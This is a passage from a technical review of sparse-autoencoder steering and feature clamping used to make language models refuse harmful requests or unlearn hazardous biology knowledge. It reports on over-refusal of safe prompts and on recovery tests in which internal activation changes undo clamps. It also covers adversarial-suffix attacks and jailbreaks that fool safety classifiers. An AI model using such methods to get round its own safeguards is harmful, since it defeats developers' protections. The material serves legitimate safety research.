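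Some broad effects were welcome. Amplifying a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories the researchers measured, and the model answered the bias questions about as accurately as before. In a preliminary comparison on political questions, prompting had about as many side effects as feature steering. Anthropic concluded that steering may not yet reliably make targeted changes.

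### Too strong a value or the wrong place

On most prompts, a high clamp both switches on a feature that would have been off and sets it to an unusually high value. A researcher could separate these effects with two tests. Holding the feature at a normal value on prompts where it is usually off would show whether activating it there causes losses. Raising it far above normal only on prompts where it is already active would show whether the high value causes them. Repeating both tests with unrelated features and with random directions of the same length, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did for other effects, would show whether any of the losses are specific to the refusal feature.

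O'Brien and colleagues ran parts of this comparison by clamping both of their refusal features to low values on every prompt. With the features clamped at 4, MMLU fell by only 3 points, to 65.8%, and GSM8K rose slightly, to 84.5%. At 6, the scores were 61.7% and 81.7%. Forcing the features on everywhere therefore did little harm at low values, which counts against the idea that the large losses come only from activating the features where they don't belong. However, it isn't clear whether 4 or 6 is a normal value for these features.

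The low clamps also protected the model against an automated attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13% at a clamp of 4, and to 3% at 6. The researchers had optimised the strings against the model without steering, so an attacker who optimised them against the steered model might do better. These results also don't show whether refusal would survive other changes inside the model.

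In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the feature's own value instead of clamping it, which should have less effect where the feature is nearly absent. Multiplying by 100 barely changed MMLU and GSM8K scores, but it raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 22% to 33% without increasing refusals of unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced the MMLU score to 1.8%, far below chance, so the model must have stopped giving valid answers to most questions. The researchers infer that the feature is faintly present even on benchmark questions. But such large factors turn a faint signal into a strong one, so the experiment again fails to separate the effect of where the feature is amplified from the effect of how large its value becomes.

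*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) comes closer to testing features at their normal values. The method runs the model on a set of prompts and finds, at each layer, the feature whose activity while the model writes correlates best with a successful response. In a safety test, success means refusing a harmful request. The method then adds each selected feature's direction at a strength equal to that feature's average value in successful responses.

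The project's web page, *CorrSteer* (2025), gives results for refusal steering in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at several multiples of this strength. The harmful requests come from the HarmBench benchmark and the safe ones from XSTest.

| Multiple of the usual strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 46.4% | 54.6% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 7.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 2.4% | 9.5% | 21.9% | 36.7% | 6.5% |
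| MMLU accuracy | 52.2% | 52.3% | 52.0% | 51.4% | 49.9% |

At the usual strength, the model refused about nine times as many safe requests as before, while its MMLU score hardly changed. At twice that strength, it became incoherent and almost stopped refusing. These results and those from low clamps in Phi-3 Mini suggest that over-refusal comes from the feature being active where it shouldn't be, and that the broader loss of ability comes mostly from amplifying it too much.

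The evidence has two weaknesses. Cho and colleagues' method changes a feature in every layer, so the total change may be abnormal even if each value is normal. MMLU also requires the model to produce only one letter per question, so a stable score doesn't show that the model still writes well. The score fell by just over 2 points at the strength that made the model incoherent.

Cho and colleagues report larger benefits in their main results. Averaged over five runs, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.6% to 73.8%, and MMLU accuracy rose from 52.2% to 55.5%. The method selects new features for each benchmark, so we can't infer the side effects of refusal steering from the higher MMLU score. On GSM8K, even features selected for mathematics lowered the average score from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points over three runs.

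They also propose a measure of specificity called the side-effect ratio, the number of answers that became wrong divided by the number that changed. On MMLU it was 0.21 for their method and 0.41 for fine-tuning, which reached about the same accuracy. Their method changed 879 answers, of which about 185 became wrong, while fine-tuning changed 2,724, of which about 1,100 became wrong. This is a real advantage, but it was measured on the task the features were chosen to improve. An edit could have a low side-effect ratio on refusals and still make the model worse at mathematics.

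### Refusal steering in newer models

Amplifying a single refusal feature has a similar drawback in newer models. He et al. amplified one in each of two Qwen3 models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 40.5% to 54.9%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.4% to 30.7%. On XSTest, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, and refusals of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. Refusals therefore rose more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones in both tests. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on XSTest, where refusals rose by about 17 points on unsafe prompts and 5 points on safe ones.

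He and colleagues wanted the model to refuse whether or not the request was harmful, and they did not test its general ability while steering. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", a test that can't distinguish a helpful answer from nonsense. In most of their tests, steering with a randomly chosen feature reduced refusals almost to zero, probably because it disrupted the model. Refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at moderate strengths of the refusal feature and collapsed at higher ones, as in Gemma 2.

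In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that amplifying refusal is not enough when the model is already inclined to comply. Their method therefore also suppresses features that support the harmful answer. It first runs the model without steering and uses the first few words of the answer to identify the 12 features that contribute most to the harmful continuation. It then sets those features to zero throughout the final answer. It also amplifies two refusal features, but only for the first eight tokens, to start a refusal.

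The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with 300 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks. Without steering, the model gave a harmful answer to about 90% of them, partly because the researchers had revised the prompts until they worked on this model. The table includes a gated version, which steers only on prompts that look harmful. MT-Bench grades longer written answers out of 10.

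| | No steering | CorrSteer | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90.3% | 43.7% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals | 3.7% | 23.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Broken text | 0.3% | 20.3% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Refusals of matching safe prompts | 3.7% | not given | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 46.3% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.25 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

REINS produced many more clear refusals and much less broken text than the version of CorrSteer that Ding and colleagues adapted for this test. CorrSteer was at a disadvantage because it learns from refusals the model already gives, and this model gave few. REINS also outperformed a baseline that Ding and colleagues attribute to O'Brien and colleagues, but the version they tested suppresses features instead of amplifying refusal, so the comparison doesn't show how well the original method would have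 done.

Without the gate, REINS is not very specific. The model's MT-Bench score fell by more than half, a loss that Ding and colleagues understate as "some reduction" in open-ended ability. The share of prompts on which the model followed explicit formatting instructions also fell by half, from 42% to 21%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by less than 5 points. One likely reason for the losses is that REINS suppresses features that support whatever answer the model has begun to give, which on a harmless prompt is the answer the user wanted.

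### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

The gate removed nearly all of these side effects. It compares the features active on the prompt with the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and steers only if the match is close enough. In testing, it switched steering on for 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues had tried the same idea with a separate language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. When they set their main feature to 12 on prompts classified as unsafe, Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones. It scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts was 10 percentage points lower than with constant steering because the classifier mistook some of those prompts for safe.

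The specificity in these results comes from the classifier, so they don't show that the feature itself has become more specific. The model keeps its general ability when the gate is closed because it runs without steering, but when the gate opens by mistake, the user gets the same damaged model as before. Both groups also tested their classifiers in favourable conditions. Ding and colleagues calibrated their gate on two thirds of their prompts and tested it on the rest, which came from the same process. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier released by WildGuard's creators and warn that jailbreaks can fool such classifiers.

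A developer with a reliable classifier could also skip steering and return a standard refusal whenever the classifier flags a prompt. That would take less computation and could not produce broken text. Steering would be more useful if it helped when the classifier is unsure, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, because the model could then still answer harmless requests. But this requires a refusal feature that preserves the difference between safe and unsafe prompts, which their main feature did not do well.

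### Predicting side effects before steering

Running a full set of benchmarks for every candidate feature takes a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether measurements that need less compute could identify in advance which features would cause fewer side effects.

The reasoning starts from small edits. Suppose we add α times a feature's decoder direction d to the activation h. If α is small, the change in some later feature j is approximately

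α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

where φⱼ(h) is the value of the later feature and ∇φⱼ(h) is the direction in which that value rises fastest. The edit changes many later features if d overlaps with many of these directions. A feature whose decoder direction lies close to many others in the dictionary might therefore have more side effects.

Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3.1-8B, by adding each feature's direction with α = 1. Duan measured side effects partly by counting the features at a later layer that changed by more than a small threshold. Duan then tried to predict this count from measurements made without steering, such as how crowded the feature's direction is, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly it would affect the output directly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.38 in Gemma 2, 0.56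 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia and 0.63 in Llama.

A developer would want to use such predictions to choose features, but the results for this use were less consistent. Duan compared features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy, on new text. For the same size of effect on the output, the clean group disturbed 26% fewer later features in Llama, 13% fewer in GPT-2 small and 4% fewer in Gemma 2, with no reliable difference in Pythia. The clean group's effects also pointed in a more consistent direction across contexts in GPT-2 small and Pythia, but not in Gemma 2 or Llama.

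The best single predictor of how many later features would change also differed between models. It was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on the output in Llama. A developer would therefore have to steer a sample of features in each new model to learn which measurements matter.

Duan's experiments used Wikipedia text and counted changes in features, not refusals or wrong answers. A change in a later feature may do no harm, and a feature that disturbs few others could still ruin the model's arithmetic. The approximation behind the method also holds only for small edits, while refusal steering often needs large ones. The predictions could help a developer shortlist features, but these would still need testing at the planned steering strength.

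## Whether controlling the features controls the behaviour

Suppose a developer can stop an unwanted behaviour by clamping certain features, with acceptable side effects. Clamping holds fixed only the part of the activation that those features measure, and the behaviour might return if another part changes.

### What a complete bottleneck is

A set of features is a complete bottleneck for a behaviour if, while the developer holds those features fixed, no change from a stated class brings the suppressed behaviour back. This property is called behavioural completeness. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) contrasts a complete bottleneck with a causal handle, which only has to change the behaviour.

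The earlier three-number activation, h = (3, 1, 0.5), shows the difference. Features 1 and 2 read the first two numbers, and the 0.5 is reconstruction error. Now suppose the model shows some behaviour whenever

h₁ + 4h₃ > 2

The score on the left is 3 + 2 = 5, so the behaviour occurs. Clamping feature 1 to zero lowers the score to 2, which is not above the threshold, and the behaviour stops. Feature 1 therefore has a causal effect on the behaviour. But if h₃ then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the score becomes 2.4 and the behaviour returns. Feature 1 is still 0 and feature 2 is still 1, so a developer who monitors both features would not detect the change.

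Whether a feature is a complete bottleneck can depend on the clamp value and on the class of changes. Clamping feature 1 to −3 lowers the score to −1, and h₃ must then rise by more than 0.75 to restore the behaviour. If the class contains only changes to h₃ of at most 0.5, feature 1 is a complete bottleneck at −3 but not at 0. If the class has no size limit, feature 1 is not a complete bottleneck at either value.

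Without a size limit, the condition requires that nothing else in the activation can bring about the behaviour once the developer has clamped the features. The condition is met if the behaviour depends on the activation only through the clamped features, as it would in the example if the rule were simply h₁ > 2.

Clamping a few features leaves most of the activation free to vary. Suppose a developer clamps 20 features in an activation of 2,304 numbers. Each feature's reading depends only on the activation's component along one direction, so the activation can change perpendicular to all 20 directions without affecting any of the readings. That leaves at least 2,284 free dimensions, at one layer and for one token. Leaving none would require clamping at least 2,304 features and would fix the entire activation regardless of the input.

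The count doesn't show that any particular clamp fails, because the behaviour may not depend on the free directions. But a developer needs some evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the clamp provides none. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list a related assumption behind work on SAEs, that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. They examined ten interpretability papers, three of them on sparse dictionaries, and found that none had a section stating such assumptions.

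### Why a complete circuit is something else

Research on circuits uses "completeness" in an older sense. A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task inside a model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in the indirect-object task, and proposed a test of its completeness.

Their circuit has 26 attention heads. To run it alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. The circuit then showed 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the repeated one.

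A circuit can do well on this measure and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit alone matches the model's performance, so a researcher who has found one has no sign that the other exists. To expose the gap, Kevin Wang and colleagues remove the same components K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare the average preference F that remains:

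|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

For a complete circuit, this difference is small for every K. In the example, let C be one of the twin circuits and let K be all of C. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still succeeds by using the other twin, so the difference is large.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers built subsets head by head to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) later found that the circuit also fails to reproduce errors that the full model makes. Random tests had made the circuit look much better than a deliberate search for failures did, and they could do the same for a clamp.

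Circuit completeness means that a description includes every part the model uses, while behavioural completeness means that holding some features fixed prevents a behaviour. Neither implies the other. A circuit might include everything the model uses in ordinary runs, but a dormant component outside it could still produce the behaviour if activated. And if every route to a behaviour passes through one feature, clamping that feature prevents the behaviour, even though the feature alone is a very poor description of how the model produces it.

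### Recovery tests with the clamp still on

In a recovery test, researchers keep the features clamped and check whether other internal changes can restore the suppressed behaviour. Cui and colleagues ran such tests on four tasks, counting only cases in which the clamp stopped a behaviour the model otherwise showed.

In one task, the researchers set the features for a category of text to zero until a probe trained to recognise that category no longer detected it. On the indirect-object task, they clamped features that favoured the right name, which made GPT-2 small prefer the repeated name. On a multiple-choice quiz about hazardous biology, they clamped biology features below zero, as Farrell and colleagues had done. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the unclamped model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options.

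| Task | Features clamped | What counts as recovery | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Features for the category, to zero | The probe detects the category again | 74.9% on average |
| Indirect object | Features favouring the right name, to zero | The model prefers the right name again | 37 of 37 |
| Biology quiz | Biology features, below zero | The model chooses the right answer again | 90 of 91 |

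Cui and colleagues measured no movement in the clamped features on the quiz and very little on the probe task, where their measure of reactivation averaged 0.002. When they let the changes act on the clamped features too, that average rose to 0.013, but recovery rose only from 74.9% to 81.9%. Most of the recovery therefore did not depend on reactivating the clamped features.

Clamping refusal features in a small Gemma model made it refuse harmful requests that it had answered before. With the clamp still active, the model no longer refused in 23 of 24 outputs, and 15 of the 24 resembled the original answer. Nearly all of this effect came through the reconstruction error.

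The probe result is the least surprising of these because it concerns what a classifier can read from the activation, not what the model writes. Such probes are usually linear, so they compute a weighted sum of the activation. Unless the clamped features' directions account for all of the probe's weights, some permitted change will raise that sum, so considerable recovery was likely from the geometry alone. The underlying benchmark is also in doubt. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it uses the same probes to select the features and to score the effect of removing them, and that a recent audit recommends against it.

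The quiz gives better evidence, since it measures the model's own answers and the clamped features stayed where they were. However, its 91 cases are orderings of questions, and one question can supply up to 24 of them, so all 91 could come from as few as four questions. The published confidence interval for the recovery rate, 94.0% to 99.8%, assumes the cases are independent, so it is probably too narrow.

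### How a concept can survive in other features

A suppressed behaviour can return through the clamped features themselves, through other features in the dictionary, or through the reconstruction error. The clamped features seem to matter least in these tests. In the refusal experiment they moved by about 13% of their clamped size on average, nearly all of it downward. But when Cui and colleagues applied only this part of the change, none of the 24 outputs stopped refusing.

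One reason other features matter is feature splitting, in which a small SAE represents a concept with one feature and a larger SAE divides it among several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to those beginning with a capital "L". Clamping either one leaves the other active. Such splitting is fairly easy to handle because both features have clear labels.

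Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature with a clear general label stays inactive on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific feature also represents the general concept there. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", for which a more specific "short" feature was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation.

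To check whether this affected the model's output, the researchers prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn such features. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1, with s standing for "starts with S" and t for "short". The word "short" then has the activation s + t. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two values of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single feature along s + t, rescaled to length 1, needs only one value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favours the single feature. Merging the two directions doesn't reduce accuracy because the word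 "short" always starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a synthetic test with four known concepts. The SAE learned one feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only with another, it merged the two in the way just described. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Training a wider SAE is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

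Because of absorption, clamping a feature to zero can have no effect on inputs where another feature represents the concept instead. The "starts with S" feature is already at zero on "short", yet the model can still identify the first letter. Similarly, clamping a general biology feature could leave behind the biology component of narrower features, such as one for a particular virus. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only on spelling, so we can't infer from their rates how often this would happen with dangerous topics.

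Refusal also involves more than one feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposes one model's refusal direction into features for hedging, politeness, official language and apology, among others. Only one of them produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically different directions can control refusal in much the same way. A list of features associated with refusal may therefore include many that hardly affect it and omit some that do affect it.

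A small set of features can also omit information needed for a safe response. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) studies a controller that decides whether a model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. In one test with the small model SmolLM2, the controller received the governing policy and two on-off SAE features. Both features were off for a request involving an accessible meeting and a referral, and also for a request to fabricate supporting documents.

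Human raters preferred helping with the first request and refusing the second. With their ratings converted to losses between 0 and 1, choosing the best response for each request gives an average loss of 0.05. The controller has to treat the two requests alike, so its best option is to refuse both, which gives an average loss of 0.3125. The researchers picked this pair as an illustration after seeing the data. Across 96 cases from policy areas they had not used for fitting, the best possible controller of this kind had an average loss about 0.11 to 0.12 higher than one with full information.

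Training can't close that gap, because it comes from information the features leave out. But two on-off features are a very small selection, and Li and Shen compared them with a full description of each case, not with the full activation. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the missing information was in other features, in the reconstruction error, or not in the activation at all.

### What the reconstruction error carries

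Even clamping every feature in the dictionary would leave the reconstruction error uncontrolled, because the standard edit adds it back. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that much of this error is not random noise, so leaving it uncontrolled may matter.

Linear functions were fitted to about 150,000 activations from Gemma and Llama models and tested on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the SAE's reconstruction error. Another predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error therefore isn't just noise unrelated to the activation. Larger SAEs also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that some content remains hard for SAEs to represent as they get larger.

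Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part they could predict linearly and a part they could not. Both parts affected the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the model uses what is in the error. However, these experiments measured prediction on ordinary text and don't show that any particular behaviour depends on the error.

How much passes through the error depends on the measure. One measure is the error's share of the activation's variance. Another is its share of the influence that researchers traced from input to output, which was 39% in a study of an 18-layer model cited by Shi and colleagues. That study used a relative of the SAE that spans several layers. Shi and colleagues warn that the two measures are not interchangeable, since one describes the activation's variance and the other its effects.

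A small part of the variance can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split each concept's direction into two parts, one of which typically contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's matching part brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. Neither part was an SAE's reconstruction error, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what SAEs miss, but it means an SAE that explains 90% of the variance could still miss most of what matters for some behaviour.

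The SAE's training data also affects what ends up in the error. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model from a few interpretable features, and that an SAE trained on chats did better. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller problem in Gemma. The original SAE's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, and further training on chats raised this to 0.98. The share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction missed fell from about 26% to 4%.

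Better training data can therefore move a behaviour out of the error and into features that a developer could clamp, once someone has identified them. Someone would have to identify them again for each dictionary, because even SAEs trained on the same data can differ greatly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights.

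Cui and colleagues divided each change in the refusal experiment into parts and applied each part alone. The part that the SAE's features do not account for, the reconstruction error, produced the full effect in 23 of 24 cases, while changes in unclamped features produced it in two. The researchers conclude that the reconstruction error retains enough information to produce the behaviour.

The result does not support so strong a conclusion. The clamp had stopped the behaviour with the original error still in place, so that error was not enough to produce the behaviour. The researchers restored it by adding something new that the dictionary did not capture.

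Small changes also tend to fall outside the dictionary, whatever their purpose. If 100 features are active and a change is too small to switch on any others, the reconstruction can move along at most 100 directions, out of perhaps 2,304. Most of an arbitrary small change would then count as reconstruction error. The experiment shows that later layers respond to directions the dictionary does not cover, which is enough to defeat the clamp, but it does not show whether the model had kept the behaviour there. One could investigate this by swapping the original errors between quiz questions while the clamp is on.

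### What clamping more features did

When a clamp fails, an obvious response is to add more features. Cui and colleagues tried sets of 5 to 61 refusal features and, for each set, looked again for prompts that the model answered without the clamp but refused with it.

| Features clamped | Suppressed cases | No longer refused | Resembled the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 16 (94%) | 15 (88%) |
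| 10 | 36 | 36 (100%) | 27 (75%) |
| 20 | 45 | 42 (93%) | 31 (69%) |
| 30 | 59 | 58 (98%) | 28 (47%) |
| 61 | 64 | 64 (100%) | 8 (12.5%) |

Clamping larger sets of features suppressed the behaviour on more prompts, but the refusals remained about as easy to undo. This is unsurprising, because clamping 61 features in an activation of 2,304 numbers still leaves at least 2,243 directions free.

The last column changed much more. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to damage from the broad clamp, in line with the known side effects of strong refusal steering. A developer who only wants to prevent the original answer might see the decline as progress, because clamping the largest set prevented that answer in 56 of 64 cases. But with 30 or more features, the researchers also counted broken or merely negative openings as suppressed behaviour, so these rows are not strictly comparable with the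 earlier ones. A clamp that works by making the model incoherent would also be of little use on ordinary requests.

### Whether the change restored the behaviour or supplied it

Cui and colleagues say that the clamps suppressed these behaviours without eliminating them. Part of this follows directly from the results. If a set of features is a complete bottleneck, no change from the stated class can bring the behaviour back, so a single successful change, however it works, shows that the set is not a complete bottleneck.

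The claim that the clamp left the behaviour in place is stronger, because it assumes that the change released something the model still had. A change tailored to a particular outcome might instead create that outcome.

Earlier work gives reason to take this possibility seriously. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) looked for vectors that would each make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence without changing the model's weights. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), the tests used 256 passages from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and a vector succeeded only if the model reproduced the passage exactly. We wouldn't conclude from a success that GPT-2 had been suppressing the passage, because a vector of hundreds of numbers could hold the information itself.

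A quiz answer contains far less information than a passage. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, and choosing between two names takes one. A tailored change could therefore restore the right answer by favouring one option, even if the clamp had made the model's knowledge of biology completely unusable.

A suitable control would use the same kind of change, with the same size limit and the same features clamped, to push the model towards an answer it never gave when unclamped. The target could be a particular wrong answer on the quiz or a third name on the indirect-object task. If the changes produced these answers just as easily, recovery would be weak evidence about what the clamp had left intact. If wrong answers needed much larger changes than right ones, that would be good evidence that the model still had the knowledge. Cui and colleagues do not report such a control, although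 every quiz question comes with three wrong answers that could have been targets.

In six quiz cases, changes limited to a size of 2 restored none of the right answers, a limit of 5 restored four, and a limit of 10 restored all six. This shows that the clamp still suppressed the right answers when the changes were small enough. It doesn't show whether the restored answers came from the model or from the changes themselves, because supplying an answer would also take a change of some minimum size.

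Random changes of the same size would be a weaker control. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), random vectors as long as an ordinary steering vector had little effect on GPT-2-XL, but random vectors ten times as long noticeably changed its output. If random changes failed to restore the quiz answers, we would know that not just any disturbance undoes the clamp, but a tailored change could still be supplying the answer.

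Cui and colleagues infer from a successful change that the model does not rely on a single internal route for the behaviour. But the change may have opened a dormant route, one the model never uses in unedited runs, as happened in the experiments by Makelov and colleagues. The inference therefore assumes that the intervention does not activate dormant parallel circuits, which Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity. It needs more evidence to support a claim about how the model normally works. A developer trying to keep a behaviour out should still worry about a dormant route if something other than a researcher's edit could open it.

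The refusal figures cover only 24 cases from 520 prompts, because on most prompts the unclamped model gave no usable answer or the clamp did not produce a refusal. The figures also depend on one set of features. Another set left only two usable cases, and in both the model's original answer was broken text.

The count of 23 comes from an automatic detector that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", so it can mistake nonsense for an answer. When the researchers automatically sorted the same outputs by how they began, they found 19 apparent answers, four partial refusals, and one refusal or broken text. They say manual labels are still pending. On a second collection of prompts, none of the 43 outputs was still a refusal, but only 19 resembled the original answer. The resemblance counts are therefore a better guide to how often the original behaviour returned.

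Cui and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They claim only that recovery is possible in the settings they tested. Recovery might be harder with other dictionaries, broader clamps across several layers, or interventions trained to resist it, and they suggest that stronger defences should also monitor the reconstruction error. They describe the test as a diagnostic, not a practical attack, because it requires access to the model's internals and a separate change for each prompt. Someone who can only type text may be unable to produce the same changes.

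## Suppressing knowledge and removing it

A clamped behaviour may return, which matters most when the behaviour is giving out dangerous knowledge. Unlearning can either suppress such knowledge, so that the model still holds it but doesn't use it in its answers, or remove it from the model.

### What suppression and removal predict

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal unlearned model as one that behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted data. Checking this directly would mean training a second model from scratch without that data, which is too expensive for large models. Researchers instead look for signs that the knowledge is still in the unlearned model.

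| Test | Knowledge removed | Knowledge suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | The model still can't answer | The model may answer some versions |
| Reorder the answer choices | It guesses in every order | It may be right in some orders and wrong in others |
| Retrain it lightly on related facts | Facts left out of the retraining stay unknown | Those facts may return as well |
| Inspect its activations | They show no sign of the right answer | They may still favour the right answer |

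If any of these tests finds the knowledge, the method didn't remove it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because thorough suppression could pass the same tests. The retraining test also has to exclude facts that the model could work out from the retraining material.

In a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, retraining on some of the facts restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning. Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust than it is when researchers first teach a model the facts through separate fine-tuning, instead of using facts from its original training.

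### Why a low quiz score cannot tell them apart

Most of the research on hazardous knowledge uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It measures how often a model correctly answers multiple-choice questions, each with four options, related to hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part has 1,273 questions and the cybersecurity part has 1,987. The score is a proxy and doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

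On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model with no knowledge of the subject should score about 25%, but so will a model that has all the knowledge and always chooses option A, if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Unlearning can make a model choose one letter more often. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a fine-tuning method that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to the original. When Farrell and colleagues applied it to a small Gemma model, the model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%.

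When the four choices are put in all 24 possible orders, the right answer comes first in six of them. A model that always chooses A is therefore right six times, which is also the average for a model that guesses, so accuracy across the orders can't distinguish the two.

Accuracy can also fall when nobody has tried to make the model forget anything. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on one quiz dropped from 100% to 48.1% when the prompt stated a harmful intent.

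High scores can also be misleading. Farrell and colleagues found 172 WMDP biology questions that one Gemma model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options. It still answered 39 of them correctly in every order when shown only the options. The longest option is right in 42% of the biology questions, so a model can do fairly well through test-taking habits such as choosing the longest option. If unlearning disrupts those habits, the score will fall without any loss of biology knowledge.

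### Clamping biology features in two Gemma models

Farrell and colleagues used two instruction-tuned models of about 2 billion parameters, one from Gemma's first generation and one from its second, with SAEs of about 16,000 features. Like Cui and colleagues, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. The older model answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly in the original order, but only 172 in every order. Muhamed and colleagues give a count of 522 for the newer model.

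In the newer model, the researchers looked for features that were often active on text related to biological weapons but rarely on Wikipedia. They clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 to a negative value wherever those features were active. To check for side effects, they tested the model on MMLU questions about American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 tokens of web text.

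Clamping lowered quiz accuracy about as much as RMU did. It lowered accuracy on the MMLU questions more than RMU, but harmed the prediction of web text less. Clamping 10 features harmed that prediction less than clamping 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve before clamping could match fine-tuning.

None of the four MMLU subjects was biology, where we would expect the worst side effects. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much harmless biology the model lost along with the hazardous part.

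### Why zero ablation did so little

Farrell and colleagues found that zero ablation was ineffective when they looked more closely at the older model. One feature was active on text about evolution and natural selection, and its activation peaked at 10.88 on the WMDP biology data. They chose a question on which this feature was active and the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.99.

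Clamping the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and clamping it to −5 made very little. Between −10 and −15, the right answer became less likely. At about −20, the model gave one of the wrong options a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30.

One explanation is that the feature wasn't necessary. Other features, or the reconstruction error, may carry the same information, and a negative value works because it cancels their contribution too. Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever the activation contains more than 5 units of some direction. The feature supplies 10 units before it is clamped, and other sources supply 12. Setting the feature to 0 leaves 12 units and setting it to −5 leaves 7, so the answer stays right in both cases. Setting it to −10 leaves 2, and the answer changes.

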